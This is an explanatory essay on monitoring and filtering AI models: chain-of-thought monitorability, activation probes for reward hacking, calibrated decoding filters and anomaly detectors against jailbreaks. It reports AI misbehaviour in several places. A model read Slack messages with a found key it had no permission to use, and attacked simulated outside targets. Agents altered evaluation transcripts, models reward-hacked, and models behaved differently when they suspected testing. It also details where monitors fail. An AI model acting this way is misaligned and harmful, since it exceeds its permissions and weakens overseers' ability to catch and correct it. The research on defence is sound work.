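According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company requires monitoring of all internal reinforcement learning and evaluation runs that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. In August, OpenAI extended the requirement to everything else that Astra does with tools internally.

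OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds an overhead of roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, though this varies widely between workloads. Anthropic's probe and classifier add about 1%. The two systems do different jobs, so these figures are little help in judging which is more efficient. But a 20% overhead gives a developer a reason to monitor only its riskiest work, and before July OpenAI concentrated on the runs it considered riskiest.

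The most serious alerts go to OpenAI's safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false positive, they are expected to pause the activity. This rule stops runs when the evidence is unclear, so it also interrupts some harmless work.

OpenAI also aims to send each alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system finding something suspicious, so an hour could pass before anyone pauses the run. That would have been soon enough at Hugging Face if the warning had come a day ahead, but it is far too slow for an agent that can delete a database in seconds. The news site Transformer quotes OpenAI's warning that, with Astra's external monitoring, harmful actions can occur before the monitor intervenes.

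### Half as many serious flags

To estimate how often Astra would misbehave in practice, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks its employees had given its coding agent, Codex. It kept each conversation up to the last turn and had both GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra write a new ending. A language model simulated the tools' responses. A monitor then rated each ending for misalignment on a scale from 0 to 4, where 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to.

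OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 34 flags at level 3 or above for Astra (0.063% of tasks), 53% fewer than the 73 for Sol (0.135%). Neither model received a flag at level 4. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages, although nothing in the conversation gave it permission.

The drop is unlikely to be due to chance alone. If the flags were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be a reduction of about 30% to 69%. Less severe flags, at levels 1 and 2, also fell, from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%, although flags for searching for credentials became more common.

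A change in the monitor's accuracy is harder to rule out, because OpenAI judged misalignment by reading the chain of thought. If Astra's reasoning contains less evidence of misbehaviour, the flags will fall even if the misbehaviour doesn't. Let $a$ be the number of serious actions by each model and $r$ the share of them that the monitor catches. Ignoring false positives,

$$\frac{a_{\text{Astra}}}{a_{\text{Sol}}} = \frac{34}{73}\times\frac{r_{\text{Sol}}}{r_{\text{Astra}}}$$

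If the monitor catches the same share of both models' serious actions, Astra took 53% fewer of them than Sol. If it catches 80% of Sol's and 60% of Astra's, the true drop is 38%. If it catches 80% of Sol's and 37% of Astra's, there is no improvement.

Tests of the models' actions, rather than their reasoning, suggest that much of the improvement is real. OpenAI placed both models in simulated workplaces with email, browsers and sales software, and counted outcomes such as unauthorised payments and leaked data. Sol produced such outcomes in 18.8% of cases and Astra in 3.4%. When OpenAI gave the models its rules on when to ask for the user's approval, as it does by default for users, the rates fell to 8.0% for Sol and 3.0% for Astra.

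Either kind of test can mislead if the model behaves better when there are signs that it is being tested. In the Codex simulation, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be under evaluation in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Without those cases, the drop was 57%. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, found much higher rates in its own tests of Astra, up to half of all samples. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way.

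Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident, had a different objection. According to Transformer, he found it discouraging that specific misbehaviours had dropped from high rates to almost none, because this looks like fixing individual problems instead of their common cause. OpenAI partly answers this by saying that it built several of the tests after training had finished. On one of these, which measured whether a model works around access restrictions, the failure rate fell from 64% to 19%.

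The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found failures in its own test, a simulated cybersecurity exercise that appeared to have internet access. Astra attacked simulated outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, but in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly.

### Less evidence in the reasoning

The same system card reports a substantial decrease in how well monitors can judge Astra from its chain of thought. OpenAI used tests like those in *Monitoring Monitorability*, in which one model does a task and a second model answers a question about how the first did it. In some tests, the prompt includes a hint, and the second model judges whether the hint influenced the answer. In others, it identifies which steps the first model took, or judges whether the first model's code cheats on the task.

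The score combines the monitor's true positive rate with its true negative rate, the share of innocent cases that it clears. In its basic form, it is the product of the two:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR}\times\text{TNR}$$

A monitor that catches 80% of misbehaviour and clears 90% of innocent cases scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0 because it clears no innocent cases.

Monitors that saw only the reasoning scored lower on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote less, and the gap narrowed when the reasoning was long. In two tests, however, Astra's long reasoning was also less informative than Sol's. In one of them, a hint shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons Astra wrote appeared unrelated to the hint.

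Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol. Part of this improvement is real, because Astra's final answers mentioned the hints more often. But monitors that saw both reasoning and actions generally did worse on Astra, so the gain from actions didn't make up for the loss from reasoning.

Controllability, measured by how often a model follows instructions about the form of its reasoning, rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra on reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens. Astra could sometimes avoid detection when testers told it to. OpenAI saw no evidence that the model could hide reasoning it needed for a task inside unrelated text, so the first condition still offers some protection on hard tasks.

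That protection shrinks as models solve harder problems without writing anything down. Transformer reports that AISI found Astra could solve mathematics problems this way that would take a human expert about half an hour, roughly ten times as long as the problems Sol could manage.

### The dispute over the cause

OpenAI attributes most of the loss to shorter reasoning and to Astra's greater ability to work without it. It is still investigating why controllability rose during reinforcement learning. It is fairly confident that it didn't directly grade the chain of thought to any significant extent, and quite confident that changes to the model's architecture are not the cause.

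Some critics doubt the last point because Astra uses a technique called recurrent depth, which runs the same layers several times before the model writes each token. The model can therefore do more computation per token and may need fewer written steps. The day before the launch, Marcus (2026) responded in *Red Alert* to a report in The Information about a new technique behind Astra. He argued that such techniques could make monitoring difficult or impossible.

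OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) supports part of each position. It examined both proxies and found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase controllability, which is consistent with OpenAI's account of Astra. But it also found that some architectural changes improve a model's ability to reason without writing. OpenAI's denial in September concerned controllability, so recurrent depth could still have made Astra's reasoning shorter, and shorter reasoning accounts for most of the lost monitorability.

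The researchers also found that lower perplexity improves reasoning without written steps. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and developers try to reduce it in every new model. Ordinary progress therefore weakens the first condition even if the architecture stays the same. The researchers call both proxies imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

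Much of the criticism concerns how OpenAI acted on its findings. Transformer called the release irresponsible, because the evidence that Astra is well aligned depends partly on reasoning that has become less reliable. Tomek Korbak, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that monitorability was a core part of the company's safety strategy and had "no good substitute now". The essay *Astra is hard to monitor* praises OpenAI's statements but argues that they play down how much has been lost.

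OpenAI considers alignment the main protection and monitoring an additional one. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said at the launch that the company would stop scaling up its models if monitorability fell below a certain level, which he didn't specify. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki was also an author of the 2025 position paper. The position paper recommended that developers evaluate and report monitorability. Under the EU's code of practice, developers make that report in a filing to the EU's AI Office.

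### Probes for reward hacking

If the text contains too little evidence, a monitor can read the activations instead. Nobody appears to have done so at Hugging Face. Henry notes that the investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts. He adds that METR, one of the two organisations involved, found that agents had altered parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The changes were small, but METR could not rule out that it had missed better ones.

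The agents had been trying to cheat on their test, an example of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, describes probes that detect reward hacking in *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026). The company found a direction for reward hacking by comparing average activations on simple, artificial coding examples.

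To check what the direction represents, the researchers looked for web text that scored high on it. They found passages about computer chips designed to do well on speed tests and about an image-conversion program that cheated by hiding information it would need later. These passages share little with the coding examples except the idea of gaming a measure, so the direction probably isn't just tracking an accidental feature of the code.

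Goodfire reports that the probes detected cases that language models reading the chain of thought missed. It also found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts by three leading open models on three benchmarks. These figures include milder behaviour, such as copying a remembered solution when instructed to solve the problem.

A probe could be useful in training runs where cheating is this common and still raise too many false alarms in ordinary use, where cheating is rarer.

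Goodfire suggests pausing training runs when a model is hacking and fixing the tasks that encourage it. Rewarding the model for low probe scores would be riskier, because it might learn to evade the probe while still hacking. Developers run a similar risk when they grade a model's reasoning.

### When the signal appears

The signal must also appear early enough for a monitor to stop a hack in progress. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, tracked this signal token by token in three small open models. They fine-tuned one version of each model on ordinary instructions and another on examples of reward hacking, then trained a classifier to tell the two versions' activations apart.

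The classifier first uses a sparse autoencoder to turn each activation into a set of features, which it compresses into a shorter vector $z$. For token $t$ at layer $\ell$, it computes a probability of hacking, then averages over all $T$ tokens and $L$ layers:

$$p_{t,\ell} = \sigma(w_\ell \cdot z_{t,\ell} + b_\ell), \qquad P = \frac{1}{LT}\sum_{\ell}\sum_{t} p_{t,\ell}$$

An answer counts as a hack if $P$ is at least 0.5. Wilhelm and colleagues compared these labels with GPT-4o's labels for the finished answers. The comparison included versions of the models trained on mixed data, which the classifier had never seen. The table gives the F1 scores.

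| Share of hacking examples in fine-tuning | Falcon3-7B | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

These scores are less impressive than they look, because a high F1 is easy to get when hacks are common. If 80% of answers were hacks, a monitor that flagged every answer would score 0.89. The training labels also record which version of the model produced an activation, not whether the answer was a hack, so the classifier may have partly learned to recognise other effects of the fine-tuning.

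The timing of the signal differed between models. In Llama, it was strongest early in the reasoning and then faded, while in Qwen it rose towards the end. In Falcon, it came late when the training data contained few hacking examples and was spread more evenly when they were common. A monitor that averages over the whole chain of thought can miss both early and late signals. If 128 of 512 tokens score 0.9 and the rest score 0.2, the average is 0.375, and the answer passes a threshold of 0.5. A running average would stay above 0.5 for almost 300 tokens if the high scores came first, long enough to halt the answer, but would never reach 0.5 if they came last. A short window like the one in the Gemini probes would catch both patterns.

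### Translating activations into text

A probe can answer only the question its designers trained it on. An investigator who doesn't yet know what to look for needs a more open-ended tool. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe one built at Anthropic. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer $V$ turns an activation $h$ into a written description, and the reconstructor $R$ tries to recover the activation from that description alone. Training makes the difference between the two as small as possible, which one can write as

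$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - R(V(h))\rVert^2$$

If an activation represents both that the user is a nurse and that the text is in French, the reconstructor cannot accurately recover it from a description that mentions only the French. The loss therefore trains the verbalizer to include more of what the activation contains, without anyone having to label the activations.

The loss does not require a description to be true or even readable, so the two models could in principle develop a private code that reconstructs activations well but misleads a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions read plausibly and became more informative during training, and they checked their main findings with other methods.

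Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The descriptions showed cases in which the model represented its situation as a test but did not mention this in its text, so a monitor reading the chain of thought would have missed them. On a benchmark in which automated investigators examine a deliberately misaligned model, those with the tool did better than those without it.

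The verbalizer is as large as the model under study, so it takes far more compute to run than a probe. If each description took 100 tokens, the verbalizer would have to write 100,000 tokens to describe every activation at one layer in a 1,000-token answer. In a cascade, it would make more sense to use it only on passages that a filter needing less compute had already flagged.

Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate activations into text. Lindsey (2026) explains in December's *Interpretability team priorities update* that the work has become more urgent because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. The team says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

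## Value-filtered decoding: a filter with a bound on false alarms

The filters described so far have measured error rates but no guarantee about new conversations. The Iris probe's false positive rate, for example, slightly exceeded its 5% limit on new conversations. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that has a guarantee. The operator sets the maximum share of safe answers that the filter may disturb, and a calculation gives a threshold that keeps to this limit on average. The filter rules out individual next tokens and lets the model continue with another, rather than halting the answer.

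### Filtering the next token

The method relies on a value function, which gives the chance that the finished answer will be safe, given the prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far:

$$V_t = P(\text{finished answer is safe} \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_t)$$

The value of a half-written answer is the chance that the unguarded model would complete it safely, taken over all the ways it might continue. If the model would do so 82 times out of 100, the value is 0.82.

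At each step, the filter removes every candidate token that would bring the value below a threshold $c$. It then rescales the other probabilities so that they add up to 1. If $\pi(y_t)$ is the model's own probability for a token, the new probability is

$$\pi_c(y_t) = \begin{cases} \pi(y_t)/Z & \text{if } V_t \ge c \\ 0 & \text{if } V_t < c \end{cases}$$

where $Z$ is the total probability of the tokens that pass.

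Suppose a user asks how to get into a car without the key, and the model has written "The quickest way is to". In this invented example, the model has four candidates for the next token, and the threshold is 0.5. The last column shows an older approach, which multiplies each probability by $e^{\lambda V_t}$ before rescaling, here with $\lambda = 2$.

| Next token | Model's probability | Value after this token | With the value filter | With reweighting |
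|---|---|---|---|---|
| call | 40% | 0.98 | 47.1% | 50.1% |
| contact | 25% | 0.97 | 29.4% | 30.7% |
| use | 20% | 0.70 | 23.5% | 14.3% |
| break | 15% | 0.30 | 0% | 4.8% |

Reweighting still picks "break" about one time in 20 and changes the relative odds of the other three words, while the value filter never picks "break" and leaves those odds as they were.

In practice, the software draws one token from the model as usual and checks it. If the token passes, the answer continues as it would have without the filter. Otherwise, the software draws up to 39 more tokens and uses the first that passes, or the one with the highest value if none passes.

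The value before this step is 0.82, the average of the four values weighted by the model's probabilities. Removing "break" raises it to 0.91. Einbinder and colleagues prove that filtering with the exact value function never lowers the chance of a safe answer.

### The bound and its proof

Sometimes the value dips below the threshold during an answer that would have ended safely. The filter then changes an answer that needed no change. The theorem limits how often this happens:

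$$P(V_t < c \text{ at some } t \mid \text{safe}) \;\le\; \frac{c}{1-c}\; E\left[\frac{1-p(x)}{p(x)} \,\Big|\, \text{safe}\right]$$

Here $p(x)$ is the chance that the unguarded model answers prompt $x$ safely, and $E$ is the average over prompts that received safe answers. The theorem assumes that the filter uses the exact value function and that safe and unsafe endings both remain possible until the model finishes writing.

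The proof follows the evidence against an answer as the model writes it. For a single prompt, let

$$S_t = \frac{1-V_t}{V_t}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{P(y_1,\dots,y_t \mid \text{unsafe})}{P(y_1,\dots,y_t \mid \text{safe})}$$

The first expression divides the current odds of an unsafe ending by the odds at the start, so $S_t$ begins at 1 and rises as an unsafe ending becomes more likely. The second follows from Bayes' rule and divides the probability that an unsafe answer starts with these tokens by the probability that a safe answer does.

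Among safe answers, $S$ is a martingale, which means that its expected value after the next token equals its current value. This holds because multiplying each possible new ratio by the token's probability in safe answers cancels the denominator and leaves the token probabilities in unsafe answers, which add up to 1. By Ville's inequality, a martingale that starts at 1 and never becomes negative has at most a $1/L$ chance of ever reaching a level $L$.

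The value falls below $c$ exactly when $S_t$ rises above $L = \frac{1-c}{c}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$. For one prompt, the chance of disturbing a safe answer is therefore at most $1/L$, and averaging over prompts gives the theorem.

When we average the bound over safe answers, each prompt is weighted in proportion to $p(x)$, which cancels the $p(x)$ in the denominator. If $P$ is the overall share of safe answers, the bound becomes $\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{1-P}{P}$.

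Simple counting gives the same result. Suppose a model writes 840 safe answers and 160 unsafe ones, and the threshold is 0.2. When an answer's value first falls below 0.2, its chance of ending safely is, by definition, less than 20%. The answers that fall below the threshold should therefore include at least four unsafe ones for every safe one. Only 160 answers are unsafe, so the filter should disturb at most 40 safe ones, or 4.8% of the 840.

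That figure is an average over all prompts. For a prompt the model answers safely only half the time, the same threshold allows the filter to disturb up to 25% of the safe answers. People with good reasons to ask about dangerous subjects may therefore get much weaker protection against false alarms than the average user.

### What the bound leaves out

A filter that never intervenes satisfies any limit on false alarms, so the bound doesn't guarantee that a filter prevents much harm. Einbinder and colleagues also prove that, with the exact value function, any partial answer that passes the filter has a probability of at least $c$ of ending safely, but $c$ is only 20% in the example above.

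Computing the exact value function would mean considering every possible ending, so the researchers train a probe to estimate it. The theorem doesn't hold for these estimates, so they set the threshold with conformal risk control, a general method for keeping an expected error below a limit (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, *Conformal Risk Control*, 2024).

They first collect $n$ safe answers from the unguarded model and record the lowest estimated value in each. These lowest values show which of the answers any given threshold would disturb. For a limit $\alpha$, they choose the highest threshold that satisfies

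$$\frac{(\text{safe answers disturbed}) + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

With 860 safe answers and a limit of 5%, the threshold must be set so that the filter disturbs at most 42 of them, one fewer than 5% of 860. This difference accounts for chance variation in the sample. If the next safe answer comes from the same source as the 860, the filter will disturb it with a probability of at most 5%, averaged over the sets of answers that the researchers might have collected. This bound holds however bad the estimates are, but a poor estimator leads to a lower threshold, so the filter prevents less harm.

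Neither guarantee covers inputs chosen to fool the estimator. If an attacker finds a prompt that makes the estimator assign high values to harmful text, the harmful answer passes the filter, even though the limit on false alarms still holds.

### Safer answers only at high limits

Einbinder and colleagues used three small open models (Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 4 E4B) and prompts from three public safety datasets. They trained the estimator on 5,000 prompts with 16 or 24 answers each. Llama-3.1-8B labelled the training answers and judged the final results. The researchers agreed with its labels on 256 of 280 examples, but a filter trained on one judge's labels will probably score better with that judge than with others.

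The table gives the results on HH-RLHF, one of the datasets. Without the filter, 84% of answers were harmless. The standard errors are about 1 to 3 percentage points for harmlessness and 3.5 for helpfulness.

| Limit on safe answers disturbed | Harmless | Helpful | Left unchanged | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83.0% | 50.0% | 83.2% | 68.9 |
| 25% | 89.5% | 47.5% | 63.6% | 65.4 |
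| 45% | 93.5% | 45.0% | 44.2% | 61.7 |
| 65% | 96.0% | 43.0% | 31.4% | 57.4 |
| 85% | 96.0% | 42.0% | 12.8% | 44.7 |

At the 5% limit, the answers were no safer than without the filter. They became safer at limits of 25% and more. Those limits would be too high for a filter that halts answers, but this one only changes the wording of the answers it disturbs, so the user still gets a reply.

At the 5% limit, the problem seems to be the low threshold rather than the estimator. The filter changed 16.8% of all answers, and only about 4 percentage points of that can be safe answers, so it must have changed roughly three-quarters of the unsafe ones. Yet about as many answers ended up unsafe as before, probably because a low threshold lets a replacement token pass even when the answer is still likely to end badly. If the filter had halted the answers it changed, it would have stopped most of the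 harm.

A public version of the classifier shows the same pattern. HenDav reports in *value-steer safety value head (Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3)* that the filter barely intervenes at the calibrated threshold and the share of unsafe answers stays about the same. A stricter threshold cut that share from 46.2% to 35.9% on 2,178 new prompts but also lowered a helpfulness score from 0.532 to 0.466.

Changing a token can also make an answer worse. Einbinder and colleagues published several examples in which the model declined a harmful request without the filter but began to help with the filter on, an error that halting can't cause.

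The researchers compared the method with ARGS, Controlled Decoding and CARDS, three earlier methods that also use a safety score to favour some tokens over others. All three changed every answer. At a given level of safety, the value filter's answers stayed closest to those of the unguarded model. The filter also matched or beat them in the trade-off between safety and helpfulness on two datasets, but had no such advantage on the third.

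The researchers then added random noise to the estimates and compared the value filter with Controlled Decoding, using settings with similar estimated safety. The value filter produced more harmless answers in 14 of 15 comparisons. However, these settings allowed it to disturb 45% to 85% of safe answers, depending on the dataset, while Controlled Decoding ran at the weakest setting they had tried. The result doesn't show how well the value filter works with noisy estimates when the limit on false alarms is low.

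### Halting at a calibrated threshold

The same calibration works for a filter that stops the model mid-answer. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) use a separate model to score safety after each token, reasoning step or conversation turn. Their conformal risk control (CRC) monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold, which they set by the rule above.

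The rule also sets a minimum number of safe examples. A limit of 5% requires at least 19, because with fewer, the added 1 is enough to exceed the limit. A limit of 0.05%, about the share of queries that Anthropic's 2026 classifiers refuse, requires at least 1,999.

The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can still produce a threshold that breaks the limit. Schirmer and colleagues also test a stricter version, which keeps to the limit for, say, 90% of calibration sets. This version catches less because it needs a lower threshold, and it usually needs more calibration examples.

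Value-filtered decoding doesn't limit how many harmful answers are missed. Calibrating on unsafe examples instead does, but the operator then has no control over false alarms. In tests on mathematical answers, where "unsafe" meant incorrect, a strict limit on misses led to many false alarms. The limit on misses also holds only if future harmful answers come from the same source as the calibration examples. That may be roughly true of mistakes in mathematics, but attackers look for cases that the filter's designers didn't include.

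The guarantee limits false alarms, but the monitor still needs a good score to catch harmful answers. DeepLearning.AI's *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models* reports that, with false alarms limited to 20%, the CRC monitor caught about 99.5% of harmful answers on one dataset but only 32% of harmful conversations on another. Schirmer and colleagues took the scores for the first dataset from an existing model trained on the same kind of data, and those for the second from Llama Guard, a general-purpose safety classifier. Using the language model's own uncertainty about each token as the score would take almost no extra computation, but it worked much worse. In the mathematical tests, with a 30% limit, the monitor caught about half of the incorrect answers this way, compared with more than 90% using a dedicated model's scores.

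On the dataset where the CRC monitor caught 32%, a more complex monitor called e-valuator caught 54%, though it raised its alarms later. It uses the whole history of scores to estimate a ratio much like $S_t$. One version halts when that ratio reaches the level given by Ville's inequality, but it exceeded its false-alarm limits of 5% and 10% on one model. The inequality requires the exact ratio, but e-valuator only estimates it, a problem that Einbinder and colleagues' calibration is meant to solve.

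### Redirecting the answer

Fonseca, Bell and Stoyanovich (2025), in *Safeguarding Large Language Models in Real-time with Tunable Safety-Performance Trade-offs*, also let the model continue after a flag. Their filter, SafeNudge, scores the latest token with a probe. When the score passes a threshold, the software inserts a hidden sentence into the model's text, worded as the model's apology for starting an unsafe response and its promise to make the rest safe. The software then repeats the last few tokens after the hidden sentence so that the visible answer reads smoothly. SafeNudge does this at most once per answer.

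The researchers tested it on 260 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, simulating a jailbreak that had already worked. The share of unsafe answers fell from 55.4% to 25.0%. They report this as a 30.4% reduction, but it is a drop of 30.4 percentage points, or a 55% reduction relative to the original number of unsafe answers. On a version of the model without safety training, the share fell only from 82.7% to 72.3%, probably because the hidden sentence works by prompting the model to use its safety training.

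Time per token rose 32%, from 0.223 to 0.295. The model's score on a test of following ordinary instructions fell from 0.61 to 0.55. Raising the threshold would reduce the effect on ordinary answers but let more harmful ones through. The operator has to find the right setting by trial, because SafeNudge does not bound either error.

For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues built a filter that removes every next token their classifier considers unsafe, which is nearly the same rule as value-filtered decoding without the calibration. It left 45.4% of answers unsafe, produced much less natural text than SafeNudge, and took 0.685 per token, more than twice as long. Replacing a token leaves the earlier text in place, which continues to lead towards a harmful answer, while SafeNudge's hidden sentence affects every token that follows. This may also be why value-filtered decoding changed so many unsafe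 answers at the 5% limit without making them safe.

The test was favourable to SafeNudge because its classifier was trained on answers to requests from the same two collections. The study included no attacks adapted to the filter.

### Whether a weaker filter can be reliable

A bound on false alarms does not show whether a filter can reliably catch harm. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) studied this question for filters that are weaker than the model they guard. Their main theorem covers filters that read the prompt and run much faster than the model. Designers may test prompts on the model while training the filter, but the filter has no access to the model's weights or activations when in use. The theorem relies on an assumption from cryptography that some problems take a minimum amount of computing time, whatever the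 method.

Under these conditions, an attacker can easily produce harmful prompts for some models that no such filter can tell from harmless ones. The filter then flags both kinds at about the same rate, so if it flags 1% of harmless prompts, it catches about 1% of these attacks. Calibration can't help, because moving the threshold changes both rates together. Ball and colleagues found similar barriers for filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them.

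A second theorem covers filters that read both the prompt and the answer, including those that use more computation than the model. It limits these filters only when harm is hard to judge from the text, as in a complex business plan that subtly excludes certain customers.

Both theorems prove that such models exist, but they don't show that any current model is one of them. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models in their proofs may behave in contrived ways, but point out that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial before someone exploited them. The theorems rule out a method for making every model safe by filtering it from outside, though a particular filter may still guard a particular model well. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) makes a similar point about verifying that a model is aligned. Computational limits count against a general procedure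 for this, but they don't make every restricted case hard.

Ball and colleagues also conclude that an AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment. This conclusion goes further than their proofs, since a developer has some choice over which model to build and deploy. The first theorem would not apply to a filter as powerful as the model, but its developers would then have to make sure the filter itself was safe.

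Neither theorem applies to a filter that reads the model's own activations, because both cover only filters that read text alone. A filter weaker than the model may also benefit from reading activations, because they may contain the results of computation that the model has already done and the filter lacks the resources to do. Value-filtered decoding and SafeNudge both read activations, but a CRC monitor that gets its scores from Llama Guard does not.

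Such a filter may still fail even though the theorems don't apply to it. A small probe may be unable to extract what the model has computed, and no probe can find a harm in the activations if the model doesn't represent it. Google DeepMind's probe, for example, missed about twice as many disguised attacks as a language model that read only the text.

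## Anomaly detection: stopping when activations depart from a norm

Einbinder and colleagues calibrated their threshold on safe answers alone, but they needed unsafe ones to train the estimator. A pure anomaly detector needs no unsafe answers, because it stops the model when activations are too far from those recorded during ordinary use.

An anomaly filter might catch harms that nobody listed. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) argue that lists of known harms favor attackers, because an attacker needs only one new kind of prompt while the defender has to keep extending the list. They expect even new jailbreaks to stand out, since a jailbreak has to depart from ordinary language to exploit a weakness in the model. The approach depends on that expectation, which is less plausible for a harmful request in plain words.

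### Measuring distance from normal

The simplest measure is the straight-line distance from the average normal activation. It treats all directions alike, although normal activations vary much more in some directions than in others. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by comparing each deviation with the usual spread in its direction. Its square is

$$D^2(h) = (h-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu)$$

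where $\mu$ is the average normal activation. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ contains the variance of each entry and the degree to which entries vary together.

Suppose an activation has two entries that vary independently around 0, with variances of 9 and 1. The points (3, 0) and (0, 3) are both at a straight-line distance of 3 from the average. Dividing each squared deviation by its entry's variance gives the first point a score of 3²/9 = 1 and the second a score of 3²/1 = 9. The second score is higher because a deviation of 3 is ordinary for the first entry but rare for the second.

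The formula also gives high scores to unusual combinations of values. If both variances are 1 and the entries have a correlation of 0.8, the point (1, 1) scores 1.1 and the point (1, −1) scores 10, although neither entry is unusual by itself.

The correction can greatly improve detection. Ganguly and colleagues tested both distances on embeddings of 10,000 safe texts and 2,000 toxic ones. An embedding is a vector that a separate model computes to represent a text's meaning. The straight-line distance separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.733, and the Mahalanobis distance with 0.944.

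When activations have many dimensions, even normal ones lie far from the average. If they follow a bell curve in every direction, their average squared distance equals the number of dimensions, so a typical activation with 64 entries has a squared distance of about 64. Designers therefore set the threshold from the distances of normal examples. They also usually compress activations first, because estimating the covariance matrix takes 8.4 million different numbers for 4,096 entries, compared with 2,080 for 64.

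### How TrajGuard follows an answer

In *TrajGuard*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) use these distances to stop a model partway through an answer. They had found that jailbreak prompts often produce activations close to those of harmless prompts. As the model writes the harmful answer, though, its activations drift towards those that openly harmful requests produce. The drift took more than 37 tokens to pass the threshold in Llama-2-7B, but passed it almost at once in Vicuna-7B.

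TrajGuard needs two reference points for each layer it monitors. Liu and colleagues computed an average and covariance from 8,000 harmless instructions and another pair from 10,000 harmful ones. They used a separate set of jailbreaks to help choose the eight layers they monitored.

At each new token, the software averages the activations of the last three tokens in each layer and compresses the result to 64 numbers. It then computes

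$$r_{\ell,t} = d^{\text{harmless}}_{\ell,t} - d^{\text{harmful}}_{\ell,t}$$

for layer $\ell$ and token $t$, where each $d$ is the distance to one of the reference points. The score rises as the answer moves away from the harmless average and towards the harmful one. (The main text of the paper uses squared distances and the appendix takes the square root. The sign of $r$ is the same either way.)

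The software smooths $r$ over eight tokens, leaving out extreme values, and averages it over the eight layers to get $\bar r_t$. A moving average then gives the final score:

$$p_t = 0.8\,p_{t-1} + 0.2\,\bar r_t$$

The filter pauses the answer after three consecutive scores at or above the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and $\bar r_t$ jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there. The next six scores are 0.20, 0.36, 0.49, 0.59, 0.67 and 0.74. The last three exceed 0.5, so the filter pauses the answer at the sixth token.

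A language model then judges the prompt and the unfinished answer. In the main experiments, this was the guarded model itself, instructed to reply with one word, "safe" or "unsafe". If the verdict is "unsafe", the answer ends. If it is "safe", the software resets the score to zero and the guarded model continues writing.

### Results on twelve attacks

Liu and colleagues tested TrajGuard on four small open models, using 100 harmful requests and 12 published jailbreak methods. The table gives the average share of attacks that succeeded.

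| Model | No defence | Qwen3Guard on prompts | TrajGuard | TrajGuard's worst result on one attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52% | 7% | 2% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 8% | 4% | 14% |
| Mistral-7B | 75% | 9% | 10% | 19% |
| Vicuna-7B | 75% | 8% | 5% | 16% |

The paper reports an average defence rate of 95%, which includes attacks that would have failed anyway. Of the attacks that succeeded without a defence, TrajGuard prevented about 92%. Its lead over Qwen3Guard is small, and the comparison favours TrajGuard, because Liu and colleagues ran Qwen3Guard only on prompts. On the larger Qwen3-32B, 5% of attacks got past TrajGuard. (The appendix gives this as 0.05%, apparently by mistaking a fraction for a percentage.)

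None of the attacks adapted to the filter. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with full access to the model and the defence could in theory steer the activations to avoid detection, but leave this problem open.

TrajGuard stopped attacks after an average of 18 to 86 tokens, depending on the method. In the slowest case, the model had already written two-thirds of the 128 tokens the test allowed.

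TrajGuard raised few false alarms. Liu and colleagues tested it on 250 harmless questions from XSTest that sound dangerous. Vicuna-7B refused 37% of them on its own, and TrajGuard added 1.5 percentage points. It added no refusals on ordinary instructions. False alarms were rare mostly because of the second judge. In another test on harmless prompts, TrajGuard added 1.0 percentage points of false alarms with the judge and 18.4 without it.

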